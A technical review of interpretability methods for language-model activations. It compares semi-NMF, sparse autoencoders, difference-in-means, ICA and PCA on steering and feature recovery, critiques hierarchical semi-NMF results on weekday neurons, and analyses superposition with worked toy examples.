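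Averaging over two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, Wu and colleagues reported scores of 0.894 for asking for the concept in the prompt and 0.615 for LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights. Difference-in-means scored 0.239 and SAEs 0.165. These scores aren't comparable with those of Shafran and colleagues, which leave out instruction-following and come from models without instruction training. But difference-in-means also beat SAEs in Shafran and colleagues' experiment, so their experiment compared semi-NMF with a baseline already known to beat SAEs.

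Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features*, argued that sparse autoencoders steer poorly when the wrong features are chosen. They gave each feature an input score, for how well it captures patterns in the input, and an output score, for how understandable its effect on the output is. Features rarely scored high on both, so a feature chosen for its clear examples is often poor for steering. After they removed features with low output scores, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with supervised methods.

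In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen changed the labels as well. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each SAE feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active and checked how well that share predicted each tag. They dropped tags with too few posts and features with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature, whereas by their account AxBench had used one value for all features.

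On Gemma-2-9b-it, features from several forums reached about the level AxBench had reported for LoRA but remained below prompting. As a control, Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with their existing Neuronpedia labels, and these scored about as poorly as in AxBench. Leaving out Arad and colleagues' output-score filter made only a modest difference, so most of the gain in this setting seems to come from something else.

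Part of the improvement probably comes from easier concepts. A tag like "baseball" is simpler than many automatically written labels, and prompting improved with the new labels too. The LoRA score was measured on AxBench's original concepts, so the claim that SAEs match LoRA relies on scores from different concepts. Shafran and colleagues' experiment has the same weakness. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that the gap between SAEs and prompting also nearly closed on the concept score alone, which simpler labels wouldn't fully explain.

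They show how much an SAE's score depends on which features the analyst picks, and they report that they couldn't steer the instruction-following version of Llama-3.1-8B well with the Llama Scope SAEs. Shafran and colleagues picked their SAE features at random, and they used Llama Scope as the SAE baseline for Llama. Semi-NMF's lead on that model may partly reflect a weak set of SAEs.

### One feature or many

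An analyst can also steer with a group of SAE features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) does this to handle conflicts between knowledge sources, change the sentiment of a text, and make text less toxic. Its simplest method takes examples with and without the desired behaviour, finds the SAE features whose average activation differs most between the two, and adds those features together. The method uses the same kind of labelled examples as difference-in-means, but keeps only part of the difference.

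SAEs often split one concept into several similar features, some of which can fall outside the selection. Liu and colleagues therefore also tried a version that adds the nearest neighbours of the highest-ranked features, weighted by similarity. The table shows the percentage of successful outputs.

| Model and task | No steering | Difference-in-means | Selected SAE features | With neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
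| Llama-2-7B, knowledge conflicts | 38.1 | 63.6 | 68.5 | 68.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, sentiment | 38.2 | 45.0 | 59.7 | 62.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, toxicity | 62.8 | 67.9 | 80.8 | 85.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, knowledge conflicts | 41.1 | 60.3 | 58.5 | 59.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, sentiment | 38.5 | 42.5 | 46.9 | 47.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, toxicity | 62.5 | 70.8 | 73.8 | 73.8 |

The selected SAE features beat difference-in-means in five of the six cases. The largest gains came with some loss of fluency, at least for sentiment on Llama. The selection was still imperfect. When Liu and colleagues replaced half of a group of 100 features with a random sample that included lower-ranked ones, some of the resulting groups did better than the original.

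Results for single features are less favourable. In Xie's JSON test, difference-in-means succeeded 97.6% of the time, more than twice as often as the best SAE feature. For lower-case text, difference-in-means succeeded 95.6% of the time and the SAE feature 92.2%, and both beat a plain instruction in the prompt (80%). On mathematical word problems, Xie reports that a single SAE feature beat difference-in-means once its strength was made to fade as the answer went on.

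The ranking of SAEs and difference-in-means depends on the task, how many features are added and how the analyst selects them. Shafran and colleagues' experiment used only one feature, one short prompt and no selection. Semi-NMF might also steer better with groups of features, since its dictionary, like an SAE's, could split a concept among several of them.

### The missing classical baselines

Shafran and colleagues left out PCA and independent component analysis (ICA) because earlier work had found that both do worse than SAEs in causal tests. AxBench supports this for PCA, but the earlier evidence for ICA now looks doubtful.

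ICA looks for directions along which the data are as far as possible from a normal distribution. A random direction through the activations mixes many unrelated influences, and sums of many influences tend towards a normal distribution. A direction that represents one property should instead have values near zero on most tokens and large values on a few. The algorithm first rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated, then rotates the axes to maximise non-normality. Unlike semi-NMF, it allows amounts of either sign. It can't return more directions than the activations have dimensions.

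Liu and Han (2026) point out in *ICA Lens* that an earlier comparison of ICA with SAEs used a standard, unoptimised ICA implementation, and that such implementations often fail on language models. On a million activations from each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, the standard procedure reached a stable solution in only two layers. Liu and Han scaled every activation vector to length one, so that a few very large vectors couldn't dominate, and accepted a solution once 95% of its directions had settled. These changes gave usable results in ten layers.

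They then compared ICA with public SAEs on the residual streams of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. In one test, a simple classifier has to recognise a concept from only a few features. ICA was competitive with the SAEs and consistently better than PCA. In another test, the analyst removes the features most relevant to one concept and checks whether classifiers for that concept get worse while classifiers for other concepts don't. ICA did better than the SAEs when the number of removed features was small or moderate.

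The second test is an intervention, but it measures classifiers rather than the text a model writes, so it doesn't show how ICA would do in Shafran and colleagues' experiment. It still shows that they had too little reason to exclude ICA. ICA also has much of semi-NMF's practical appeal because it needs no large dictionary or separately trained network, and Liu and Han ran it on far more data than 200 sentences.

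PCA would be a useful baseline even if it is likely to steer worse. Gillis and Kumar's result implies that plain semi-NMF fits activations almost as well as PCA, so if semi-NMF features steer much better than PCA directions from the same sentences, the constraints must be responsible. Running PCA with the same limit of 1% of neurons per direction would then separate the effect of sparsity from that of non-negative coefficients.

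### The comparison that nobody has run

None of these SAE and ICA studies includes semi-NMF, and the one steering experiment that does include it uses randomly chosen SAE features. The missing comparison would test semi-NMF and well-trained SAEs on the same list of concepts, using the same rule to select each method's best features for every concept. Jørgensen and Hansen's matching of features to tags would work for this, because it needs only the amount of each feature on each token, which semi-NMF provides in Y.

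Steering tests should compare difference-in-means, ICA, PCA and random directions on the same concepts. The experimenters would have to choose steering strengths on one set of texts and score them on another, so that a lucky choice doesn't inflate the results. They would also have to use many prompts, since a feature's effect can vary a lot with context.

The closest thing so far to a direct comparison is Suslik and colleagues' erasure experiment, but only the SAE-based method also fine-tuned the model, so the results don't show which method's directions were better. The existing evidence supports semi-NMF as a good way to get steering directions from a few hundred sentences, but leaves open whether it would beat a public SAE whose features an analyst chose carefully.

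## Neurons shared between related features

Shafran and colleagues found that features for similar concepts, such as the days of the week, share many neurons. They conclude that MLP layers represent a specific concept by combining a core of general neurons with a few specialised ones.

### Factorising the dictionary

Their method, recursive semi-NMF, treats the dictionary as new data. The columns of the first dictionary, Z₀, are patterns over neurons, just like the columns of A, so the same algorithm can rebuild them from a smaller number of broader patterns:

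A ≈ Z₀Y₀, then Z₀ ≈ Z₁Y₁, Z₁ ≈ Z₂Y₂ and Z₂ ≈ Z₃Y₃

Shafran and colleagues used 400, 200, 100 and 50 features for the four levels. Y₁ has a row for each of the 200 broader features and a column for each of the 400 narrower ones, and each entry gives the amount of that broader feature in that narrower one. A large entry links a broader feature (the parent) to a narrower one (the child), and a threshold removes the weak links. To label a parent, the analyst multiplies the coefficient matrices to get the parent's amount on every token, then looks at the tokens with the largest amounts, as before.

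Suppose the first dictionary contains a Monday feature (2, 1, 0) and a Tuesday feature (2, 0, 1), and the next level is limited to one feature. The parent with the lowest error is their average, (2, 0.5, 0.5), in which the shared neuron keeps its full weight and the other two lose half of theirs. If the winner-take-all step then kept only one neuron, it would keep the shared neuron.

Finally, Shafran and colleagues adjust all the levels together by gradient descent to minimise ½‖A − Z₃Y₃Y₂Y₁Y₀‖². The three narrower dictionaries don't appear in this formula. If the analyst recomputes them from the top level, all 400 narrow features become combinations of the 50 broadest ones.

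The idea comes from *Hierarchical Data Representation Model* (Song and Lee, 2013), which used NMF with a sparsity constraint and factorised the coefficients Y at each step instead of the dictionary Z. On news articles, the first level had separate features for oil production, oil contracts and oil refining, which the second level combined into a single "oil" topic. Factorising Y groups features that tend to occur in the same inputs, while factorising Z groups features that involve the same neurons. The choice matters for weekdays, because few tokens are about both Monday and Tuesday, but the two features can still share neurons.

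### Weekdays in GPT-2

For the main example, a language model wrote 200 sentences about units of time, including every weekday and month. In GPT-2 Small, recursive semi-NMF merged features for single days into features for the middle and the end of the week, and then into one for days of the week in general. A "weekend" feature responded to Saturday, Sunday and the word "weekend". Shafran and colleagues found similar groupings for dining and music in a more general set of sentences, but they picked these examples by hand, so it's unclear how typical they are.

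They then counted shared neurons directly. They set the largest entries of each feature to 1 and the rest to 0 to form a matrix Z̄, then computed Z̄ᵀZ̄, whose entries give the number of top neurons that two features have in common. The features for the seven days of the week shared many neurons with each other and few with randomly chosen features. Saturday and Sunday shared more neurons with each other than with the other five days, and those five shared more with each other than with Saturday and Sunday.

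Some overlap between features is expected by chance. If each feature had 154 top neurons out of GPT-2 Small's 3,072, two unrelated features would share about eight on average. Superposition could add to this, but neither chance nor superposition explains why weekdays share so many more neurons than random pairs of features do.

Counting the neurons shared by each pair of days can't show that all seven days have a common core, or that each day has neurons of its own. If three features have top neurons {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, every pair shares one neuron, but no neuron belongs to all three features or to only one. The counts also depend on which of the many equally good factorisations the algorithm reached. In the earlier example, z₁ = (1, 1, 0) and z₂ = (0, 1, 1) share one neuron, but replacing z₂ with the equally good z₂′ = (−0.5, 0.5, 1) raises this to two.

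### Amplifying the shared and exclusive neurons

Shafran and colleagues therefore identified the neurons common to all seven weekday features, and those found in only one. They amplified each group separately while the model processed "I think that", and recorded how each weekday's logit changed. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities.

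This experiment used GPT-2 Large, whereas the tree of merged features came from GPT-2 Small. The two models have different neurons, so the amplification tests whether the same kind of structure appears in a larger model, rather than testing the groups in the tree. Shafran and colleagues don't name the model used for the overlap counts.

| Neurons amplified | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
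|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday only | 2.0 | −0.8 | −1.0 | −1.2 | −0.8 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Tuesday only | −3.3 | 0.5 | −2.2 | −2.4 | −2.4 | −3.2 | −2.8 |
| Wednesday only | −2.7 | −3.2 | 2.5 | −2.7 | −4.3 | −3.2 | −2.7 |
| Thursday only | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0.6 | 4.5 | −0.1 | −1.7 | −0.5 |
| Friday only | −2.9 | −2.8 | −2.7 | −1.6 | 1.3 | −1.9 | −2.6 |
| Saturday only | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.5 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
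| Sunday only | −0.4 | −1.7 | −1.6 | −2.0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 2.6 |
| Shared by all seven | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 4.7 |

The shared neurons raised the logit of every day of the week by 4.7 to 6.0. Each day's exclusive neurons raised that day's logit by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered the others, except that Thursday's neurons also raised Wednesday by 0.6 and Saturday's also raised Sunday by 0.7. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and every exclusive group favoured its own day over any other by at least 1.7, including Tuesday's group, which barely raised Tuesday's logit.

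For the same reason, the last row is hard to interpret. Adding 5 to every token's logit would leave the probabilities unchanged. The table covers only weekdays, so it can't show whether the shared neurons promote weekdays in particular, all expressions of time, or a much wider set of words. Measuring the logit changes for months and unrelated nouns would settle this. The experiment also used only one prompt and had no comparison with random groups of neurons of the same size.

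The pattern in the other rows fits a circle at least as well as a tree. Shafran and colleagues chose units of time because earlier research had found that GPT-2 represents the days of the week in order around a circle. In six of the seven rows, the other day that gains most or loses least is a neighbour of the amplified day, and in the Wednesday row Thursday ties with Monday and Sunday. Sunday's neurons suppress Monday less than they suppress Saturday, which a division into weekdays and weekend wouldn't predict. A method that merges similar features will produce groups such as "middle of the week" even if the days lie evenly around a circle, because it has to divide the circle somewhere.

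### Feature splitting and absorption

Shafran and colleagues describe merging as the reverse of feature splitting in SAEs. In feature splitting, one feature of a small SAE corresponds to several features of a larger one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues give the example of a "math" feature that may split into "algebra" and "geometry" in *A is for Absorption* (2024). In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, they found one feature for tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". They don't think this kind of splitting is necessarily a problem, since a person can still identify both features.

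Absorption is harder to notice. Another SAE for the same model has a feature that seems to detect words starting with S, but it stays at zero on the word "short". A separate "short" feature is active instead, and its direction includes a small "starts with S" component. When Chanin and colleagues removed that component, deleting the "short" feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. For this word, the "short" feature therefore supplies the first-letter information, and anyone relying on the "starts with S" feature to find words starting with S would miss "short".

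A toy experiment by Chanin and colleagues shows why absorption happens. They trained an SAE with four features on data made from four orthogonal directions. When the directions occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When they changed the data so that direction f₁ occurred only with f₀, the SAE learned f₀ + f₁ as one feature and used its f₀ feature only when f₁ was absent. An input containing both directions needs one unit of each original feature, a total activation of 2, but only √2 ≈ 1.4 units of a single unit-length feature along f₀ + f₁. Absorption therefore lowers the sparsity penalty whenever one feature always implies another. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

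The weekday features may also be a case of absorption. Every mention of Monday is a mention of a weekday, so semi-NMF can represent it with one feature that combines the general weekday pattern with the part specific to Monday. The neurons of the general pattern would then appear in all seven features, which is what Shafran and colleagues found. Plain semi-NMF has no sparsity penalty on the coefficients, but a small k has a similar effect, because seven combined features can replace eight separate ones if the general pattern never occurs alone. The limit on neurons per feature has the opposite effect, since a combined feature needs more neurons.

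On this reading, the network has a weekday feature and seven day features, and the factorisation has combined them. Alternatively, the network may have only the seven day features, which happen to share neurons. One test would be whether the shared neurons are active together on words such as "weekday", without any day's exclusive neurons.

Shafran and colleagues argue that their results support the view that feature splitting reflects how the model combines neurons and is not necessarily a by-product of SAE training. The toy experiment suggests that, at least for absorption, both matter, because the hierarchy was in the data but the penalty determined how the SAE represented it. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) builds the hierarchy into the SAE, with low-level features grouped under top-level ones. A tree in the output of such an SAE is therefore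 not evidence of a tree in the model, and the same concern applies to recursive semi-NMF.

### Do parents have the effects of their children?

Shafran and colleagues tested this on a larger scale in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They took 50 nouns, such as "car", looked up related concepts in the database ConceptNet (a tyre is part of a car), and had a language model write 873 sentences about these relations. They then ran recursive semi-NMF with 500 features at the first level and 200 at the second. A first-level feature counted as a child if it made up at least 2.5% of a parent's total coefficients. If the coefficients were spread evenly, each first-level feature would make up 0.2%.

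For every parent with two or more children, they steered the model with each feature separately on 20 prompts and recorded which tokens' logits rose most. Let P be the parent's top 50 tokens and C the set of all tokens in any child's top 10. Then

coverage = (number of tokens in both P and C) / (number of tokens in C)

For example, if a parent's two children promote 20 different tokens in total and 9 of them are in the parent's top 50, the coverage is 0.45. The baseline pairs each parent with the same number of random first-level features. The table shows means, with standard deviations in brackets.

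| Model | Parents tested | Coverage of own children | Coverage of random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93 | 0.46 (0.20) | 0.05 (0.09) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 67 | 0.37 (0.18) | 0.00 (0.00) |

The children of a parent rarely all promoted the same token. Shafran and colleagues also computed coverage for each child separately and averaged the results, which gave 0.47 and 0.38. They take the close match with the overall figures as a sign that each parent is related to all of its children. But the match follows from arithmetic, because overall coverage always equals the average over children when the children's top tokens don't overlap. For example, a parent that covers 90% of one child's tokens and none of the other's scores 0.45 on both measures.

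### A parent made from its children

Shafran and colleagues call these results strong evidence that the hierarchy is a property of the MLP's activation space and not an artefact of the factorisation. The difficulty is that the factorisation computes each parent from its children. Before the winner-take-all step and the joint adjustment, the least-squares update gives

Z₁ = Z₀Y₁ᵀ(Y₁Y₁ᵀ + λI)⁻¹

so every parent is a weighted sum of first-level features, and its children will usually have the largest weights. W_V then maps the parent to the same weighted sum of the children's directions in the residual stream. If the later layers respond roughly linearly, steering with the parent will promote many of the tokens that its children promote.

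This would happen even if the children were unrelated. Suppose one feature raises 10 tokens about tyres by 4, another raises 10 tokens about pianos by 4, and neither affects any other token. Their average raises all 20 tokens by 2, so its coverage is 1, even though no broader concept connects tyres and pianos.

The factorisation can also produce such parents. When it has to replace two orthogonal features of equal length with one, averaging them gives the same error as keeping one and dropping the other. Going from 500 features to 200 requires many replacements, and some could combine unrelated features. The random baseline can't detect this, because it pairs parents with features that contributed little or nothing to them. The comparison shows only that parents resemble the features that contributed to them more than other features, which the least-squares formula already implies.

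Measured coverage is well below 1, so the overlap isn't automatic. The winner-take-all step removes most of the neurons in a sum, and later layers aren't linear. The 50-token limit also caps coverage for large families. Six children with no top tokens in common have 60 between them, so the parent can cover at most 83%. The coverage that the method would produce without any hierarchy therefore has to be measured.

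The most direct control would be to build artificial parents from randomly chosen first-level features, with the same number of children, the same weights and the same limit on neurons as the real parents. If the artificial parents covered their children as well as the real ones do, the coverage scores would not be evidence of a hierarchy. If the real parents scored higher, that would show that the features they combine have more in common than randomly chosen ones.

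A stricter test would learn the broad features without using the narrow ones, by factorising activations from different sentences directly with k = 200. The analyst would then match broad features to narrow ones by the tokens on which they are active, and measure coverage. Any overlap in their effects could not then be a result of building one set from the other.

The ConceptNet sentences allow a simpler check, because the analyst knows which noun each sentence came from. If the hierarchy reflects meaning, the children of one parent should respond to sentences about the same noun more often than random sets of features do. Artificial data would also help. Will, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used an artificial data set with a known hierarchy in *Neural Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Hierarchical Multilayer Topic Modeling*. Running recursive semi-NMF on one such data set and on another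 without a hierarchy would show how often it finds a tree that isn't there.

This objection applies less to the weekday experiment, because the neurons it uses are shared by features of a single dictionary and nothing in the method requires them to promote all seven days. The experiment is better evidence that related features share neurons with a common effect than the coverage scores are, but it covers only one set of concepts in one model.

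## Whether the factors recover superposed features

If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, a factorisation can have too few features, or it can fit the activations perfectly with the wrong ones. Both problems occur even with three features and two neurons, which is small enough to check by hand.

### Three features in a quadrant

Let the features be (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). The activations of inputs that contain only one feature lie along three rays in the positive quadrant of a plane. One unit of (1, 1) produces the same activations as one unit of (1, 0) and one unit of (0, 1) together.

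NMF with k = 2 fits all such data exactly by using the two outer features as its factors. This is the only exact solution, apart from order and scale, because a wider cone would extend outside the non-negative quadrant. The factorisation therefore has zero error and gives the same result on every run, but it does not recover the middle feature.

The missing feature still affects Y. Whenever an input contains only the middle feature, the two coefficients are equal, so a plot of one row of Y against the other would show a third line of points. But the activation matrix A would be identical if the network had only two features, and these sometimes occurred together in equal amounts, so no method that uses only A can distinguish the two cases.

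Raising k to 3 doesn't make NMF find the middle feature. The error is already zero, so the third feature can be any non-negative vector. Non-negative activations from d neurons always have an exact NMF with d features, namely the neurons themselves (Z = I and Y = A). A low reconstruction error therefore can't show that a layer has more features than neurons.

A penalty on the coefficients does favour the middle feature, for the same reason that it causes absorption in SAEs. If every feature has length one, reconstructing the activations (1, 1) takes a smaller sum of coefficients with the middle feature than with the outer two. With the penalty, the factorisation would therefore add a middle feature even if the network had only the outer two and they often occurred together.

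### Three features around a circle

Elhage and colleagues note that the best way to store three equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions is an equilateral triangle. The features are then 120° apart:

u₁ = (1, 0), u₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), u₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

NMF can't represent these features because they have negative entries. Semi-NMF with k = 2 can't fit them either, because they surround the origin. With k = 3, semi-NMF can fit them exactly, but it can do so with any three vectors that surround the origin. One such set is the original triangle turned by 60°, with v₁ = −u₁, v₂ = −u₂ and v₃ = −u₃. Since the three original features add up to zero, u₁ = v₂ + v₃, so an analyst who got the turned triangle would conclude that an input with only the feature u₁ had two features, v₂ and v₃.

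Convex NMF doesn't help here, because when the data surround the origin, every vector in the plane is a non-negative combination of them.

Only the sparsity of the coefficients distinguishes the two triangles. The table shows the sum of the coefficients each triangle needs when every active feature has a value of 1.

| Features active | Activations | Total with the true features | Total with the turned features |
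|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| u₁ and u₂ | (0.5, 0.87) | 2 | 1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The true features give a smaller coefficient total for inputs with one active feature, but the turned ones give a smaller total for inputs with two. If each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others, the average total is 3p(1 − p)(1 + p) for the true features and 3p(1 − p)(2 − p) for the turned ones. At p = 0.05 the averages are 0.15 and 0.28, so a penalty on the coefficients favours the true features. If p is above 1/2, the penalty favours the turned ones.

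The last row of the table shows a loss of information that no method can reverse. When all three features are active in equal amounts, they cancel. Likewise, amounts of 3, 2 and 1 give the same activations as 2, 1 and 0. Finding the right dictionary therefore doesn't guarantee the right coefficients on every input.

Some superposed features are easier to recover. In Shi and colleagues' example, a single number stores two features as h = f₁ − f₂. One-dimensional data with both signs need one positive and one negative feature, so semi-NMF with k = 2 has only one exact answer, apart from order and scale, and it is correct. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy models use such opposite pairs over a wide range of sparsity. But two pairs at right angles make four features in a plane, where three are enough for an exact fit, so the exact answer is no longer unique.

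### When sparse codes identify the features

Sparse coding describes data using a few active features from a large dictionary. The code is unique under a simple condition involving the dictionary's coherence, μ. If every feature has length one, μ is the largest absolute dot product between any two different features.

Suppose two different codes, each with at most s active features, give the same activations. Subtracting one from the other gives a combination of at most 2s features that adds up to zero. Let c be the largest coefficient in it, by absolute value. The other features, of which there are at most 2s − 1, have to cancel this one, and each can contribute at most μ|c| along its direction. So |c| can't exceed (2s − 1)μ|c|, which is impossible if

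μ < 1/(2s − 1)

When this holds, no two codes with s or fewer active features can produce the same activation, even if there are many more features than dimensions. For example, if no overlap exceeds 0.05, codes with up to ten active features are unique. The triangle has a coherence of 0.5, so the condition guarantees uniqueness only for codes with at most one active feature.

Requiring non-negative coefficients extends this a little. If coefficients can take either sign, u₁ + u₂ can also be written as −u₃, which uses fewer features and so looks like the better code. Non-negativity rules out −u₃, and any input with at most two active features then has only one code that uses two or fewer. The constraint on Y therefore helps somewhat with superposition, though it doesn't determine the dictionary.

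Recovering an unknown dictionary also requires suitable data. If two features always occur together in the ratio 2:1, their contribution is always a multiple of 2f₁ + f₂, and no factorisation can recover f₁ or f₂ separately. Each feature has to appear in varied combinations with other features, and with few enough of them at a time.

Barez and colleagues doubt that language models meet the condition on overlap, because they think correlated features and the models' complicated internal structure probably make high coherence in the activations unavoidable. One remedy they describe is to change the model. Researchers have fine-tuned a language model together with an SAE while keeping the SAE's features close to orthogonal, so that each activation vector has a unique code. This makes the features easier to recover, but they are features of the altered model.

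### A few hundred features for thousands of neurons

Shafran and colleagues didn't set out to find an overcomplete dictionary. Their largest dictionary has 500 features, which span at most 3.5% of the dimensions of an MLP layer in Llama-3.1-8B. If the layer stores more features than it has neurons, their dictionaries must leave out or merge nearly all of those features.

The data place an even tighter limit on what the method can find. Elhage and colleagues think many features in language models are rare, such as those for people with a modest public presence, who might come up less than once in a million tokens. A feature that appears once in a million tokens has a 0.4% chance of appearing in 4,000 tokens of ordinary text. A collection of 200 sentences about chosen concepts can include more examples of a few rare features, but not of thousands.

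Their winner-take-all step can help keep coherence low, which is half of the condition for unique codes. It keeps only 143 of the layer's 14,336 neurons in each feature, which makes overlap less likely, since two random selections of that size share only 1.4 neurons on average. The step doesn't limit the number of active features, which is the other half of the condition.

The limit on neurons can even exclude the true features. In the triangle, u₂ and u₃ each involve both neurons, so a limit of one neuron per feature would rule them out. The best three features within that limit would lose a sixth of the total squared length of u₁, u₂ and u₃. Whether real features involve few neurons depends on how the network uses the layer.

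Some evidence supports the assumption in MLP layers. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks with 40 ReLU neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 inputs. Each neuron represented one feature when the inputs were dense, but the networks represented more features than they had neurons when the inputs were sparse enough. At intermediate sparsity, many neurons still represented a single feature while others were highly polysemantic. Many of the polysemantic neurons had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for others, so a rule that keeps only the largest weights might work well on such layers.

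Shafran and colleagues chose a small dictionary, but semi-NMF doesn't require one, as *DUNE* shows by using an overcomplete dictionary. Their version only summarises one collection of text, so it doesn't meet Elhage and colleagues' standard for solving superposition, which is being able to enumerate all of a model's features.

### Whether a small dictionary can hold true features

A summary could still consist of true features. On a narrow set of texts, most of a network's features may be inactive, and the active ones could be fewer than the neurons. Elhage and colleagues noticed that their toy models often gave orthogonal directions to features that occurred together, so the overlap was mainly between features that rarely did. If the texts are narrow enough, the activations might therefore contain little superposition to undo.

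In the triangle, this means removing every input that contains u₃, so the remaining data lie in the wedge between u₁ and u₂. Plain semi-NMF with k = 2 still can't identify these two features, because any wider wedge fits equally well. Convex NMF couldn't recover the features from the full data, but if u₁ and u₂ each occur alone on some input, its only solution on the remaining data is u₁ and u₂.

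Narrow data can also hide distinctions between concepts. If every sentence about Paris in the collection is also about travel, a feature labelled "Paris" may be a blend of the two. This seems particularly likely when a language model wrote the sentences to exhibit one concept, because such sentences tend to repeat the same associations.

An analyst could test for blends by factorising a second collection in which the same concept appears in different contexts. A true feature should reappear in nearly the same direction, while a blend of Paris and travel should change if the new sentences are about Parisian history. The feature should also stay specific to its concept on general text. Checking this requires a larger dictionary fitted to that text, because a dictionary of 100 local features would have to reconstruct all the unrelated content too, and would use the Paris feature for it whenever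 this reduced the error.

Shafran and colleagues' detection test can't settle this question, because a feature that blends Paris and travel could easily pass when compared against sentences on unrelated topics. A direct test would use a network whose true features are known, restrict the inputs to a few of those features, and measure how close the local features are to the true directions.

Even if local features pass such tests, Elhage and colleagues don't think a local description is enough for claims about safety. Those claims have to hold on every kind of input, including inputs unlike the training data, which may activate features absent from the collection.

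### Tests with known features

Elhage and colleagues' toy models would suit such a test well. Each input is a list x of feature amounts, and each amount is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network stores the list as h = Wx, where W has fewer rows than columns. Collecting many inputs as the columns of a matrix X gives the activations

A = WX

X has no negative entries, so this is an exact semi-NMF with known factors. The columns of W are the true features, and X holds their true amounts.

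One of the models has 400 features and 30 dimensions. By Gillis and Kumar's result, semi-NMF could reproduce its activations perfectly with 31 factors, so at least 369 of the 400 features would have no factor of their own. The informative experiment would set k to 400, add a penalty on Y, and measure how many of the true directions semi-NMF recovers as the inputs become denser. Elhage and colleagues expected the overcomplete set of features to be recoverable in such small models, but their experiments examine how networks store features and don't compare methods for recovering them.

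For SAEs, the usual measure of recovery is the highest cosine similarity between each true feature and any learned feature, averaged over the true features. Recovery may be imperfect even without superposition, since absorption occurred without it in Chanin and colleagues' toy experiment.

Semi-NMF has at least been tested on images containing known objects. *Archetypal SAE* made twelve sets of 2,000 collages, each combining four objects, such as types of gem, from a pool of 9 to 20. Image networks turned each collage into one activation vector, and every method got a dictionary with as many features as there were objects in the pool. An object's score is how accurately the best single feature, at the best threshold, predicts whether the object is present. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

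| Method | DINOv2 | ResNet | SigLIP | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 76.8 | 76.2 | 76.8 | 77.0 |
| Convex NMF | 76.5 | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.3 |
| ICA | 80.9 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 82.7 |
| Semi-NMF | 83.0 | 83.3 | 83.6 | 84.2 |
| SAE with a cap on active features | 81.4 | 81.5 | 82.9 | 83.3 |
| Archetypal SAE | 94.8 | 96.3 | 96.0 | 96.2 |

Semi-NMF did slightly better than the standard SAE on all four networks. But the scores overstate what the methods learned, because most objects are absent from any one collage. Always answering "absent" is right 80% of the time with 20 objects and 56% of the time with 9. If the twelve sets cover these sizes evenly, this strategy averages about 71%, so k-means and convex NMF learned little about individual objects.

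The archetypal SAE proposed in *Archetypal SAE* did far better. It builds its features as weighted averages of data points, much as convex NMF does, so that constraint alone can't explain its lead. This may be because the test evaluates coefficients rather than directions. An SAE's encoder has its own weights, so it might detect a single gem even if the matching feature is a blend of several.

The collages also don't test superposition, because there were at most 20 objects and the activation spaces had hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The result suggests that semi-NMF separates a few mixed objects about as well as a standard SAE does, but it isn't evidence about thousands of overlapping features.

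*Archetypal SAE* compared SAEs using a second kind of known direction, the weight vector for each class in a classifier's final layer. The test finds the feature that best matches each vector and averages how closely these pairs align. For the image network ConvNeXt, a standard SAE scored about 0.17 with either 512 or 32,000 features, so a bigger dictionary doesn't necessarily come closer to directions that a network is known to use. A relaxed archetypal SAE, whose features may move a little away from the weighted averages, reached 0.56 with the largest dictionary. However, the class weights are directions for reading out a class, and a true feature needn't point the same way as the weights that detect it.

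### Reconstruction and agreement between runs

Without known features, researchers often check whether a method returns the same dictionary twice. *Archetypal SAE* trained each method four times with different random seeds, scaled every feature to length one, and matched the features of two runs one to one. Stability is the average cosine similarity under the best matching π:

stability = max over π of (1/k) Σᵢ zᵢ · z′_π(i)

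The next table shows results for DINOv2, an image network with 768 dimensions. There were 2,000 features, and each input used about 10% of them. R² is the percentage of the variance that the reconstruction explains.

| Method | R² | Stability | Coherence | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with a penalty | 83.9 | 0.710 | 0.838 | 86.8 |
| SAE with a cap | 89.5 | 0.542 | 0.728 | 141.6 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4 | 0.925 | 0.999 | 5.4 |
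| Convex NMF | 55.5 | 0.933 | 0.999 | 6.7 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3 | 0.927 | 0.973 | 5.9 |

Semi-NMF and convex NMF were much more stable than the standard SAEs but reconstructed the activations much less accurately. Unlike Shafran and colleagues' factorisations, these were overcomplete, penalised the coefficients, and ran on over 250 million activation vectors from the ImageNet photographs.

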